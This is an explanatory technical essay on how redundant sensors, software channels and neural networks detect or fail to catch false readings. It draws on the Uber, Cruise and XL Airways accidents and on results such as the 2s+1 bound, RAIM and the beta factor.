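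Even without the delay, Uber's other rules would have kept the car from stopping in time. The SUV was travelling at 43.2 mph and was about 23 metres from the point of impact when the emergency began. Uber limited how hard the software could brake and how quickly it could build up to full braking, and within those limits the car needed about 40 metres to stop. But local police put the SUV's average deceleration on that road at 0.92 g, enough to stop it in about 21 metres if full braking had begun at once. Because the software couldn't avoid the collision within its limits, it was designed not to brake hard just to reduce the impact, and the SUV hit the pedestrian at 39 mph.

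Another sensor feeding the same software would probably have changed little, because the software already had readings of her and mishandled them. But the SUV also had a separate emergency braking system from Volvo, with its own radar, camera and rules for interpreting their data. Uber disabled it whenever the test system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands.

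Volvo later simulated how its own system would have reacted to 20 variations of the woman's movement. The system avoided her in 17, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear, and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. The NTSB lists 43 mph as the top speed at which the system could avoid or mitigate a collision with a pedestrian, and the SUV was travelling slightly faster than that when Volvo's brakes would have come on. The NTSB still concluded that switching the system off without fully replacing it had removed a layer of redundancy.

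After the crash, Uber changed its software so that it kept an object's earlier positions when the object's classification changed, allowed for people crossing anywhere, and braked hard even when that could only make a collision less severe. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software recognised the pedestrian from about 88 metres and began braking more than 4 seconds before the original moment of impact. Uber also changed the frequency of its radars so that the Volvo system could stay on.

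Uber's simulation suggests that better software could have prevented the crash using the same sensors. But Uber's engineers wrote the new rules after they knew what had gone wrong. Volvo's system would have offered some protection before they found the mistake, which is a good reason to keep a separate channel even after fixing the known fault.

### The robotaxi that drove on

On the evening of October 2, 2023, a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, pulled away from a traffic light in San Francisco beside a human-driven Nissan. A pedestrian crossed the Cruise car's lane and stopped in front of the Nissan, which hit her and knocked her into the Cruise car's path.

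In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) reconstructed the sequence from reports by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the engineering consultancy Exponent. Both firms were working for Cruise, and Quinn Emanuel also represented General Motors, according to the report Cruise (2024) filed with California regulators. But much of the timeline is based on data the car recorded.

The Nissan hit the pedestrian 2.9 seconds before the robotaxi did, and a camera on the robotaxi captured the collision. The robotaxi's software lost track of her about a second later and then detected her only intermittently. She entered the robotaxi's lane 0.78 seconds before it hit her, about 21.5 feet ahead of it. Braking at that moment would have prevented the second collision, but the software sent its braking command about half a second later. The robotaxi hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her with its left front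 wheel and stopped.

The car stayed still for about a twentieth of a second. The software had classified the collision as a side impact, so it tried to pull over out of traffic. The car dragged the pedestrian, who was trapped underneath, about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph, and came to its final stop 8.8 seconds after hitting her.

The wrong classification began when the car's own body hid most of the pedestrian from its lidars just before the collision. The lidars could detect only one raised leg, bent toward the next lane, and the software placed her beside the car instead of in front of it.

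Several other sources contradicted this. A wide-angle camera on the left showed her feet and lower legs from the collision until the car's final stop. The software briefly detected the legs but did not classify or track them. The software had also been tracking a person who had just been hit a few feet away. Within about five seconds of the impact, remote staff in Arizona had connected to the car and could see and hear what had happened, but the car was already pulling over.

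The car stopped because of another misinterpretation. One wheel began to spin against the trapped pedestrian, and a diagnostic program attributed the unusual speed to a failed wheel sensor, according to a passage of the Quinn Emanuel report in The Autopian's *Internal Report Shows Cruise Didn’t Think Its Robotaxi Dragging A Pedestrian Was* (2024). As on the ispace lander, the software treated a surprising but correct reading as a sensor fault, but here it responded by stopping. Otherwise, the car could have gone on for up to 100 feet.

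A sensor aimed under the car might have prevented the dragging by covering the area the lidars could not. But it would have needed software that could recognise a person there, and the existing software had failed to do so from the left camera's pictures. Koopman argues that the car's information was enough to show that it had probably hit someone, and that it should not have moved again without permission from the remote staff. Such a rule would sometimes leave a car blocking traffic after a minor bump, but that is much less serious than dragging a person.

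Cruise also chose a software fix. In its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), which covered 950 driverless systems, Cruise said that a car with the updated collision-detection software would have stayed still on October 2. The company later closed down, so the update never had a long record in driverless service.

There is more disagreement about whether the car should also have foreseen the first collision. Exponent concluded that the robotaxi could not have predicted the accident, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. But Koopman notes that 4.8 seconds before the robotaxi hit the pedestrian, the paths it had predicted for the Nissan and the pedestrian were already consistent with a collision. The software had the readings it needed but never calculated whether the two might collide, and a better sensor would not have corrected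 that omission.

### What the cases have in common, and how often such errors happen

| Case | Error | Other evidence available | Would a further sensor have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 737 MAX | MCAS acted on one faulty vane | a second vane | not needed to detect the fault; a third vane could have helped to identify it |
| Abbott glucose sensors | false low readings | symptoms and finger-prick tests | yes, if it did not share the manufacturing fault |
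| Schiaparelli | a brief sensor limit led to a negative height | working radar, and a result that was physically impossible | a motion sensor with a wider range could have; a duplicate probably not |
| ispace Mission 1 | software rejected a correct altitude | the rejected readings, and no touchdown at the expected time | yes, if the software had compared the altimeters with each other |
| Uber, Tempe | software kept discarding a person's earlier positions | lidar, radar and camera data, and Volvo's disabled braking system | probably not; a separate braking channel probably would have |
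| Cruise, San Francisco | software mistook a frontal collision for a side collision | camera images, wheel slip and the earlier collision | possibly, under the car; a rule to stay still needed no new sensor |

In all five of the vehicle accidents, the machine already had information that conflicted with its model of the environment, but these cases may not be typical of sensing failures. Investigators write long reports about crashes that kill people or destroy an expensive spacecraft, and they can explain a crash most fully when other instruments recorded what happened. A machine with only one sensor may leave no evidence that its reading was false. Successes are also missing from these reports. If the software switches off a function because two vanes disagree, and the aircraft then lands normally, the only record may be a maintenance entry.

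Estimating an error rate requires a count of the occasions when an error could have occurred, and these counts are hard to get. Uber's test cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times by the time of the crash. If each trip carried the same small risk, one fatal crash in 50,000 trips would be consistent with a true rate from about one in 9,000 to one in 2 million. The data don't support even that range, because people counted trips on that route only because of the crash.

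Cruise had much more driving data, but its estimate was still wide. After three weeks of reviewing past drives and running simulations, it calculated that a collision of this type, with a risk of serious injury, could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. For a fleet that drives a million miles a week, that would be once every ten weeks to about two years.

The American road safety regulator, NHTSA, examined a broader set of records. According to its *ODI Resume* (2025), Cruise identified 1,113 reports as involving a conflict with a pedestrian. Five of these involved a collision, and three of the collisions caused injuries. These figures don't measure how often the software misjudged a pedestrian but no collision followed, because the person stepped back or the car was going slowly enough.

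## How many independent readings does it take to catch a false one?

The revised software on Boeing's 737 MAX uses two angle-of-attack vanes, so it can detect that one is wrong but can't identify which. This limit comes from the number of vanes, so better software wouldn't remove it. A few counting rules give the number of sources a system needs, and the example of a drone with several altimeters shows where those rules come from.

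Suppose each altimeter measures the drone's height independently, and working altimeters agree exactly. The table shows what a system can conclude from one, two or three readings.

| Readings (metres) | If at most one is false | If at most two are false |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | the height could be anything | the height could be anything |
| 100, 0 | one is false, and the height is 100 or 0 | at least one is false, and the height could be anything |
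| 100, 100, 0 | the third is false, and the height is 100 | at least one is false, and the height is 100 or 0 |

A drone with only one altimeter can't detect a false reading of 0, since it looks the same as a true one. With a second altimeter, the drone can detect the error because the readings disagree. A third lets it identify the false reading, but only if at most one is false. Readings of 100, 100 and 0 could come from a drone at 100 whose third altimeter is faulty, or from a drone on the ground whose first two altimeters share a fault. The readings are the same in both cases, so the drone can't use them to check that at most one is false.

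Let s be the largest number of false sources a system must cope with, and suppose each source can supply the fact alone. Detecting an error takes s + 1 sources, because at least one of them is correct and any false value will conflict with it. Correcting the error, which means recovering the true value, takes 2s + 1, because at least s + 1 sources then agree on the true value and at most s can agree on a false one. With only 2s sources there can be a tie, such as 100, 100, 0, 0 when s = 2.

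Three altimeters can therefore detect two false readings or correct one, but no single rule guarantees both. If the software accepts a height only when all three agree, it will detect two false readings. If it accepts any height that two altimeters share, the aircraft can keep flying with one broken altimeter, but the software will accept a false height when two are wrong in the same way. The better rule depends on what the system can do after an alarm. MCAS can switch itself off, so detection is enough, but a drone coming in to land needs correction because it still needs a height.

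### Allowing for noise

Working altimeters don't agree exactly. One may read 100.4 metres and another 99.7, so the software needs a tolerance, and an error smaller than the tolerance can pass unnoticed.

*On Redundant Observability* (Lee, Shim and Eun, 2018) shows how large an undetected error can be. Suppose each of three altimeters has noise of up to 1 metre. The paper's test compares each reading with the average of the three and raises an alarm if any differs by more than √3 (about 1.7) metres. Noise alone can never trigger it. If there is no alarm, the paper's formulas guarantee that no altimeter has an added error above about 5.5 metres and that the average is within about 2.7 metres of the true height, even if two altimeters are false. A drone can tolerate an error of that size at cruising height, but during landing it could cause the drone to stop its motors 2.7 metres above the pad.

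*Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (Mishra, Shoukry and colleagues, 2015) covers noise that has no fixed maximum, including a case with three noisy sensors, one of which an attacker controls. The method looks for a pair of sensors whose readings stay consistent, over a long enough period, with an estimate computed from that same pair. The estimate comes from a Kalman filter, a standard program that predicts the next state from a model of motion and then adjusts the prediction using new readings. Averaging over time separates a persistent error from random noise, but the system has to wait for enough readings.

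### Sensors that measure different things

Many systems need facts that no sensor measures directly. A drone with only an altimeter can still work out its vertical speed by comparing two heights. Engineers call a system *observable* if its sensor readings over some period, together with known rules of motion, determine its complete state.

Take a drone whose state consists of its height and its vertical speed, and assume that the speed stays constant. With a reading every second, the rules are:

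next height = height + speed

next speed = speed.

If the altimeter reads 100 metres and then 90 a second later, the speed is −10 metres per second. The altimeter alone therefore gives both height and speed, which makes this system observable. A speed sensor alone wouldn't be enough, because it would read −10 at any height.

Shoukry and Tabuada (2013), in *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks*, call a system *s-sparse observable* if it stays observable after the removal of any s sensors, even its most useful ones. It follows from the work of Lee and colleagues that a system can detect s false sensors if and only if it is s-sparse observable. Shoukry and Tabuada proved that a system can always recover the correct state despite s false sensors if and only if it is 2s-sparse observable.

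Three altimeters meet the condition for correcting one false sensor, since removing any two leaves an altimeter. Two altimeters and a speed sensor don't, because removing both altimeters leaves nothing to measure height. The readings below show what can go wrong.

| Sensor | First reading | One second later |
|---|---|---|
| Altimeter A | 100 metres | 90 metres |
| Altimeter B | 50 metres | 40 metres |
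| Speed sensor | −10 metres per second | −10 metres per second |

Either altimeter A reads 50 metres too high or altimeter B reads 50 metres too low. Both altimeters imply the same speed as the speed sensor measures, so the speed sensor can't show which one is wrong. If B had been stuck at 0, the fault could have been identified, because an unchanging height implies a speed of zero, which contradicts the other two sensors. Three sensors of mixed types can therefore correct some single errors, but they are not guaranteed to correct all of them.

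### Why half is the limit

To prove the 2s condition, suppose two different states could both explain the same readings, each with at most s false sensors. Together, the two explanations treat at most 2s sensors as false. If those are removed, the remaining readings are correct under both explanations, so the remaining sensors can't distinguish the two states. But in a 2s-sparse observable system, those sensors must be able to distinguish different states, so the two states must be the same.

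Conversely, suppose that removing some set of 2s sensors leaves two states indistinguishable. While the system is in the first state, an attacker makes half of those sensors produce the readings they would give in the second. The system then receives exactly the readings it would receive if it were in the second state and the other half were false, so no calculation on the readings can tell the two situations apart.

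If s is at least half the total, removing 2s sensors leaves none, and a system with no sensors can't determine anything. Guaranteed correction therefore requires more than half of the sensors to be correct, no matter what software processes the readings.

Liu (2025), in *State Reconstruction Under Malicious Sensor Attacks*, claims to get past this limit with a method for recovering the state when more than half of the sensors are false. His first theorem needs only s-sparse observability, but it provides a list of candidate states that includes the true one. In one of his examples, an object has position 1 and speed 2, and two of its three sensors are false. Each sensor implies a speed of 2, but the three imply positions of 1, 4 and 3. The true position is on the list, but one can't identify it from the readings. Liu writes that one can't find the state if it appears in the list only once.

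His second theorem requires more redundancy, so that the true state appears at least twice. Suppose five altimeters read 100, 100, 0, 37 and 512. Three are false, but only the two correct ones agree, so a program that looks for matching values will find 100. This helps with unrelated faults, which are unlikely to produce the same wrong number. Liu argues that the method is also very hard for an attacker to defeat, but an attacker who controls three of these altimeters only has to make them all read 0. The limit at half still holds whenever false readings can match.

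Finding the false sensors can also take a lot of computation. A program may have to try many sets of suspect sensors, checking each time whether the remaining ones are consistent. For 20 sensors of which up to five may be false, there are 15,504 possible sets of five. In *Secure State Estimation For Cyber Physical Systems Under Sensor Attacks*, Shoukry, Nuzzo and colleagues (2014) used a solver that rules out many sets without trying them individually. In simulations, it ran about ten times faster than the alternatives. They also found that a popular shortcut, replacing the search with an easier optimisation problem, sometimes gave the wrong answer. Testing whether a design is sparse observable is slow for the same reason, but engineers can do it before the system runs. *Secure Safety Filter Design for Sampled-data Nonlinear Systems under Sensor Spoofing Attacks* (2025) notes this for systems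 with more complicated rules of motion.

### Four, five and six satellites

The rule of 2s + 1 sources assumes that one source is enough to supply the fact. Mishra and colleagues describe a system of five sensors in which any two determine the state, but one alone may not. By that rule, five sensors should be enough to correct two false readings. But the first sensor may give the same reading in two states. If the second and third sensors match one of those states and the fourth and fifth match the other, either state would mean that two readings are false, and there is no way to tell from the readings which state is the true one.

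More generally, if determining the state takes m sources, and any m will do, then detecting s false ones takes m + s sources and correcting them takes m + 2s. For altimeters, m is 1, so the numbers are s + 1 and 2s + 1.

Satellite navigation is the best-known case with a larger m. A receiver measures its distance to each satellite by timing radio signals. It needs four satellites for a fix because it has to solve for four unknowns: its three position coordinates and the error in its own clock. The formulas give five satellites to detect one false measurement and six to correct it, which match ESA's numbers for receivers that check themselves.

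A satellite receiver needs five satellites to detect a false measurement and six to identify which one is false. Four measurements always fit some combination of position and clock error, even if one is false. With five, a false measurement generally means that no single solution fits them all, so the receiver can raise a warning. But it can't identify the faulty satellite by leaving out one at a time, because the remaining four always fit. With six, leaving one out leaves five, which normally fit only if the receiver has left out the faulty one.

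Engineers call this method receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM). A pressure altimeter can take the place of one satellite, so four satellites and an altimeter are enough to detect a fault.

The National Academies' *The Global Positioning System* (1995) describes detection with five satellites as possible "in principle". In practice, noise can hide a moderate error, and satellites close together in the sky provide a weaker check than the same number spread apart. Aircraft have used RAIM since the mid-1990s, and Blanch (2012) reports that it could bound the horizontal error to one nautical mile worldwide with high availability. That bound is adequate for crossing an ocean but far too loose for landing.

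A proposed successor, Advanced RAIM, uses two radio frequencies and satellites from several navigation systems, according to *Implementation of the Baseline Advanced RAIM User Algorithm* (2023). For certain landing approaches, it must warn the pilot of dangerously misleading information within six seconds, according to the *ARAIM Milestone 2 Report* by the ARAIM TSG, a group of American and European specialists. A later warning is of little use to the pilot, even if there are enough satellites to expose the fault.

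### When nobody can be trusted to count the votes

Voting among altimeters assumes that one working component receives all the readings. Some aircraft and computer networks avoid relying on one component by having several machines each reach their own decision, but a faulty machine can then send different values to different receivers.

Marshall Pease, Robert Shostak and Leslie Lamport proved in 1980 that reaching agreement despite f faulty machines takes at least 3f + 1 machines. The problem became known as Byzantine agreement because they later described it in terms of Byzantine generals, some of them traitors, who have to agree on a plan by messenger.

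A drone example shows why three machines can't tolerate one fault. Suppose a height computer sends either "in the air" or "on the ground" to two motor controllers, which then compare messages. Working controllers must make the same decision, and if the height computer is working, they must follow what it sent.

Suppose the left controller receives "in the air" from the height computer, but the right controller reports that it received "on the ground". If the right controller is faulty, the left one must follow the height computer and keep its motors running. If instead the height computer is faulty and sent two different messages, the left controller has the same information as before, so it must still keep its motors running. By the same reasoning, a working right controller must follow the message it received and stop its motors. The two controllers therefore do opposite things when the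 height computer is faulty in this way.

Adding a third controller, for four machines in total, solves this. Each controller compares the message it received with the two that the others report, and follows the majority. If the height computer sends "in the air" to two controllers and "on the ground" to one, all three end up with the same three messages and make the same decision. If one controller is faulty instead, each of the other two still has two correct messages and only one false one.

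The number is higher than 2s + 1 because the machines have to agree on what each source sent as well as on what is true. The fourth machine isn't needed here if messages carry digital signatures that a faulty machine can't forge, because the right controller could then prove what it received by passing on the signed message. Messages must still arrive within a known time, or a controller can't tell a silent machine from a slow one.

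### Components that test one another

In a driverless car, the software modules that interpret sensor data don't all produce the same kind of answer, so they can't simply vote. But they can still check each other. For example, a map module can reject a satellite position that puts the car in a lake, and a module that tracks motion from camera images can report that an image is too dark to use.

Franco Preparata, Gernot Metze and Robert Chien developed a theory of such checks for computer processors in 1967. In their model, some processors test others, and each test ends in a pass or a fail. A working processor always gives the right result, while a faulty one may give either. They asked how many faulty processors an outside observer can identify from the results.

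At least 2s + 1 processors are still necessary, but no longer sufficient. At least s others must also test each processor, and groups of processors must test enough of those outside the group. Suppose five processors form a ring in which each tests the next, and every test passes except the fifth processor's test of the first. If at most one is faulty, it must be the first. If two could be faulty, the second might be faulty as well, because a faulty first processor could have wrongly passed it. This ring can therefore identify only one fault, although five processors could identify two if each tested more of the others.

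Antonante, Spivak and Carlone (2020), in *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems*, applied the theory to an example system that estimates a car's position. Based only on its number of modules, 11, the system could identify up to five faults, but they found that it can identify only one. The limit comes from two modules that estimate the car's absolute position, one from satellites and the other from a map. Each is checked only by the other and by the module that fuses all the estimates. If the fusion module is faulty and the two position modules disagree, no other module can show which one is wrong.

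Adding hardware elsewhere in the car wouldn't fix this, but another test of the position modules might. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (2022), a follow-up, makes the general point that the number of identifiable faults depends on both how much redundancy a system has and how well its tests use that redundancy.

The theory optimistically assumes that a working module's tests are always right. In practice, each test catches only some kinds of error. A map can rule out a position in a lake but not one on the wrong street, so a pass is weaker evidence than the theory implies.

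Antonante and colleagues also added tests across time. A car can't jump from one place to another, so its consecutive positions should be close together. They considered three modules that produce results 100 times a second. At a single instant, the tests can identify one fault among the three modules. Adding tests that link three consecutive instants makes it possible to identify three faults over those instants.

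The theory counts a module separately at each instant, so this does not guarantee that the system can survive the failure of every module. One module that stays broken for all three instants accounts for all three faults the theory allows, and two such modules make six. Tests across time are therefore much better at exposing brief glitches than lasting failures.

### Predicting the next reading

Comparing readings over time can catch false ones because physics limits how the world can change. A program could, for example, reject an altitude reading that drops from 217 feet to zero within a second. A Kalman filter can run this check at every step without extra hardware, by predicting each reading before it arrives and comparing the two.

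A prediction is a weaker check than a second altimeter, though, because it is usually based on the first altimeter's readings. Suppose an altimeter has read 50 metres too high ever since the software began using it. The software predicts the next height from the earlier readings, so its prediction is also 50 metres too high and agrees with the altimeter's next reading.

For the same reason, a designer shouldn't add the model to the number of sensors in the formulas above. Sparse observability already includes the rules of motion, since they allow an altimeter to reveal speed. Counting them again would overstate the system's redundancy.

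A slow drift also escapes this check. If a hovering drone's altimeter reading falls by half a metre every second, even an accelerometer would help little, because it detects changes in speed, and a steady descent involves none. Lee and colleagues proved more generally that, without noise, an error escapes detection exactly when the false readings match some other state the system could be in.

A prediction from separate information does better. The software could start from a known height and add up the accelerometer's measurements, without using the altimeter. But small errors accumulate quickly, so if the accelerometer is off by 0.01 metres per second squared, the calculated height will be wrong by half a metre after 10 seconds and by 50 metres after 100 seconds. Such a prediction can expose a sudden altimeter fault but can't replace the altimeter for long.

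The model can also be wrong. On ispace's first lander, the software discarded a correct altitude reading at the crater rim and kept its own estimate. A disagreement between a prediction and a reading reveals an error, but as with two altimeters, the system needs further evidence to tell which is false.

### The number that designers have to assume

All these guarantees hold only if at most s sources are false at once, where s is the number the designers allowed for. If more are false, the software may give no warning, as when two frozen vanes outvoted the working one on XL Airways Flight 888T.

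The theorems about recovering a system's state rest on other assumptions too. Shoukry and colleagues assume that the designers know the system's rules of motion and that these are linear, but real vehicles behave in more complicated ways. They also assume that the noise has a known maximum. Mishra and colleagues assume that the set of false sensors never changes. If three altimeters fail briefly, each in a different minute, a separate vote each second can handle all three failures. But a calculation that combines all three minutes of readings may have no altimeter left that was correct throughout.

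Satellite navigation is unusual because it has years of records for estimating how often sources fail. In *Galileo Broadcast Ephemeris and Clock Errors and Observed Fault Probabilities for ARAIM*, Alonso Alonso used a threshold of 39.78 metres to identify faults in Europe's Galileo satellites and estimated their probability over five years. Designers of Advanced RAIM can use such figures to decide how many simultaneous faults to allow for. The maker of a new drone has no comparable record and has to rely more on judgement.

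Even a good record of each sensor's failures isn't enough to determine how many sensors an agent needs, because sensors can fail together. If each of three altimeters is wrong once in 1,000 readings, and the errors are unrelated, at least two will be wrong at the same time about three times in a million. A shared fault that affects all three once in 10,000 readings would make simultaneous errors more than 30 times as common.

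## When do supposedly independent sensors fail together?

On November 27, 2008, two of the three angle-of-attack sensors on an Airbus A320 froze at almost the same reading and outvoted the third, which still worked. *Synopsis, History of Flight and Organisation of the Investigation*, by France's air accident investigation bureau (BEA), describes XL Airways Germany flight 888T as a check of the aircraft's systems before its return to its owner at the end of a lease. The plane crashed into the Mediterranean near Perpignan, killing all seven people on board.

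The fault had begun three days earlier. *Hands across the sea* (David and Sartorius, 2011) explains that maintenance workers rinsed dust off the aircraft without covering the sensors. Water got into two of them and froze at cruising altitude. According to passages from BEA's *Accident on 27 November 2008 off the coast of Canet-Plage* (2010), reproduced by the aviation writer James Albright, both sensors stopped within about two minutes, one at 4.2 degrees and the other at 3.8.

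The readings matched because the aircraft was in level flight when the ice formed, so both vanes were pointing at about the same, correct angle. A sensor stuck at its last good value appears to work until conditions change. The monitoring system gave the crew no warning because the two sensors closely agreed.

About 40 minutes later, the crew slowed the aircraft to check its automatic protection against a stall, in which the wings meet the air too steeply and lose lift. They waited for the protection to act, but it never did because the two frozen sensors still indicated a safe angle. A stall warning then sounded, which showed that the third sensor was working. The captain added thrust and pushed the nose down. But the tail surface had moved automatically to full nose-up as the speed fell, and the aircraft pitched up past 50 degrees and went out of control.

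The BEA blamed both the frozen sensors and the improvised way the crew carried out the check, at about 3,000 feet when Airbus's manual called for 14,000. The crew also did not notice a warning from a more independent source. One computer estimated the aircraft's weight from the angle of attack, while another subtracted the fuel burned from the take-off weight. The two results disagreed, and a cockpit display showed a message to check the weight.

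Two sensors also froze together in 2014, at 4.5 degrees, on an Airbus A321 that had taken off from Spain. This time the false readings set off the stall protection unnecessarily, which pushed the nose down. According to *A321, en-route, near Pamplona Spain, 2014*, a flight computer then rejected data from the third sensor, which had not frozen. Technicians advising the crew by text message also focused first on the third sensor and suggested switching off its data unit if necessary. The crew tried this without success. The technicians suggested only afterwards that the other two sensors might have frozen. The aircraft landed normally in Munich. The US Department of Transportation later published a rule, apparently prompted by the same event, that required airlines to inspect or replace certain angle-of-attack sensors.

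### The beta factor

Reliability engineers use a simple measure, the *beta factor* (β), to account for shared causes like the water on flight 888T. It is the share of a unit's failures that come from a cause that makes all the units fail together. If a sensor fails 100 times and its duplicates fail with it five of those times, β is 5%. The American engineer Karl Fleming introduced the measure in the 1970s for nuclear reactors.

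Suppose each of three sensors fails once in 1,000 demands, a demand being an occasion when the system needs a reading. The system uses two-out-of-three voting, and failed sensors agree with each other. If p is each sensor's chance of failing, the chance that the vote goes wrong is about

3 × [(1 − β)p]² + βp.

The first term covers any of the three possible pairs of sensors failing at the same time for unrelated reasons. The second covers failures from a shared cause. With β at zero, the result is 3 in a million, as for the three altimeters with unrelated errors. With β at 5%, meaning that one failure in 20 has a shared cause, the first term is 2.7 in a million and the second is 50 in a million. The total is about 53 in a million, almost 18 times the failure probability without shared causes.

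The table repeats the calculation for five sensors, where the system goes wrong if at least three fail.

| β | Three sensors: wrong votes per million demands | Five sensors: wrong votes per million demands |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0.01 |
| 1% | 13 | 10 |
| 5% | 53 | 50 |
| 10% | 102 | 100 |

If each sensor fails once in 1,000 demands and the failures are independent, going from three sensors to five cuts the number of wrong votes by a factor of 300. If β, the share of failures that come from shared causes, is 5%, the same change cuts them by only about 5%. Once there are three sensors, money is therefore better spent on reducing shared causes than on buying more copies. This holds even when β is small, because shared causes account for most of the wrong votes among three sensors once β is above roughly 0.3%.

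β is hard to measure. In the example, a shared failure happens once in 20,000 demands, so a team would need a very long test to see even a handful. Engineers often estimate β by judgement instead. Under the international safety standard IEC 61508, they score a design on factors such as how far apart the units are and how much their designs differ. For sensors, the score gives a β between 1% and 10%.

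The simple version of the model also assumes that a shared cause affects every unit. On flight 888T, ice blocked two of the three sensors. When two votes are enough to decide the result, that is as bad as losing all three, but a vote among five sensors could have tolerated it. More detailed versions of the model count such partial failures separately, but they require estimating more parameters.

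### When separate programmers make the same mistakes

An obvious way to lower β is to have different people design each channel. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this idea for software in 1986. Students at two American universities separately wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the answers with those of a reference program.

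The programs rarely failed. Each failed on about 700 of the million inputs on average, and six never failed. If their failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 130 inputs. It actually happened on 1,255 inputs, and on two of those, eight programs failed together. Some programmers had overlooked the same special cases in the geometry, such as three points lying on a straight line.

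Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had already published a mathematical explanation in 1985. Some inputs are harder than others, and programmers who never speak to each other still find the same ones hard. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each program separately has a 10% chance of failing on a hard input and never fails on an easy one. Each program then fails on one input in 1,000. Two given programs both fail on 1% of the hard inputs, or one input in 10,000 overall, which is 100 times the one in a million that independence would predict.

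Voting still helped. By Knight and Leveson's counts, a vote among three of their programs, chosen at random, would have lost its correct majority on about 37 inputs in a million. A single program failed about 19 times as often on average, but if the programs had failed independently, the vote would have lost its majority on only about one input in a million. Professional programmers might have made fewer mistakes than the students, or different ones, so the experiment can't supply a β for other software. It does show that writing programs separately is not enough to make their failures independent.

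### Neural networks with separate training

Most modern perception software learns from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote, and separately trained networks can still fail together. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?*, trained networks to recognise handwritten characters and small photographs, using different training data, architectures and starting points. Even for the most diverse networks, the correlation between errors was close to 0.60. A correlation of 0 means that one network's errors carry no information about the other's, and 1 means that the two always err together.

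If two networks each misread 1% of images and their errors have a correlation of 0.60, the second misreads about 60% of the images that the first misreads. If the errors were independent, it would misread 1% of them.

Gottschalk and colleagues also added a penalty during training for making the same errors. This could reduce the average correlation to zero, but the individual networks got worse at the task. Giving the networks different "sensors" worked better. Each network received a different flat projection of three-dimensional digits, with up to five projections in total. Errors became less correlated, but not enough to treat the networks as independent. Since the views all came from the same toy digits, the errors of a real camera and a real lidar could well be less correlated.

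The team became interested in independence because testing is so expensive. They estimated that directly proving a car's perception is safer than a human driver's would take at least 1.5 trillion labelled images. Labelling them would cost at least 1.16 trillion euros, about a third of Germany's economic output in 2019. These figures rest on rough assumptions, but fatal errors are so rare that testers have to cover an enormous distance to show that they are rare enough.

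Independent channels would greatly reduce the testing needed to show that a car reliably detects dangerous objects. To show with 95% confidence that a car misses at most one dangerous object in 100 million encounters, a company needs about 300 million encounters without a miss. If the car has two independent channels and misses an object only when both do, each channel may miss one in 10,000, and about 37,000 encounters per channel are enough. In the team's most favourable case for driving in Germany, independence reduces the test data needed by a factor of more than 28,000.

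The saving disappears if the channels are even slightly correlated. When each channel misses a share p of objects and the correlation is ρ, the chance that both miss the same object is

p² + ρp(1 − p).

If two channels each miss one object in 10,000 (p) and their misses have a correlation (ρ) of 0.01, both will miss the same object about 101 times in 100 million, compared with once if their misses were independent. Confirming that the correlation is below 0.01 takes about as much driving as testing the whole car, because the company has to look for the rare objects that both channels miss.

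### Do a camera and a lidar miss the same objects?

Mobileye, which develops driver-assistance and self-driving systems, divides perception into a camera-only subsystem and another that uses lidar and radar. Mobileye states that the probability of missing a critical object is "the product of missing the object in each ...", so it can validate each subsystem against a much less demanding target.

Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) studied a different question in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, but they published the data needed to test this rule. They ran a camera-only detector and a lidar-only detector on nuScenes, a public collection of driving recordings, and noted which detectors found each of 187,544 labelled objects. The last column of the table comes directly from their results, and the other columns are calculated from the shares they published.

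| Objects | Missed by camera | Missed by lidar | Missed by both, if independent | Missed by both, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 53.6% | 39.8% | 21.3% | 31.2% |
| Within 10 metres | 18.7% | 15.6% | 2.9% | 5.2% |
| 10 to 30 metres | 42.5% | 31.0% | 13.2% | 19.7% |
| Beyond 50 metres | 77.1% | 62.1% | 47.9% | 58.3% |
| Cars | 42.6% | 28.3% | 12.1% | 23.0% |
| Trucks | 50.6% | 29.3% | 14.8% | 26.4% |
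| Pedestrians | 57.9% | 50.8% | 29.4% | 37.1% |

The product is too low in every row. Overall, the camera missed 78% of the objects that the lidar missed, but only 37% of those that the lidar found. The two detectors had trouble with the same kinds of objects. For instance, when an object was more than 50 metres away and returned fewer than five lidar points, both missed it about 91% of the time.

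Adding the camera still cut misses substantially, from 15.6% of objects within 10 metres with the lidar alone to 5.2% with both sensors. The camera was especially useful for small objects: 16.8% of traffic cones were found only by the camera, compared with 2.9% of trucks. A designer who wants fewer misses therefore has good reason to use both sensors, but it is hard to calculate how many misses will remain.

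The error here is less than a factor of two, but it could be much larger in a better system. The figures for objects within 10 metres imply a correlation of about 0.16 between the two sensors' misses. If each sensor missed only one object in 10,000 and the correlation stayed the same, joint misses would be about 1,600 times as common as the product rule predicts. Nobody knows whether it would stay the same. Better sensors might lower the correlation by removing the shared misses first, or raise it by removing the easy misses and leaving only objects that neither sensor can detect.

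Mobileye's product rule, which multiplies the two channels' overall miss rates, gives the wrong answer when misses are linked, even if the link arises only because each row pools very different objects. The row for cars includes a car just ahead and another far away behind a hedge. Misses might be independent among cars at the same distance and equally visible, yet appear linked when all cars are counted together, just as hard inputs linked the failures of Knight and Leveson's programs. Mobileye could instead multiply the rates separately for each kind of situation and then average the results, but it would first need to know which situations are hard for both channels, including ones too rare to have turned up in testing.

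The data also have other limits, so they can't be used to estimate Mobileye's own error rate. Cao and colleagues' main results come from one pair of detectors, and the share of objects that both detectors missed fell when they tried stronger ones. Mobileye uses its own software, and its second channel has radar as well as lidar.

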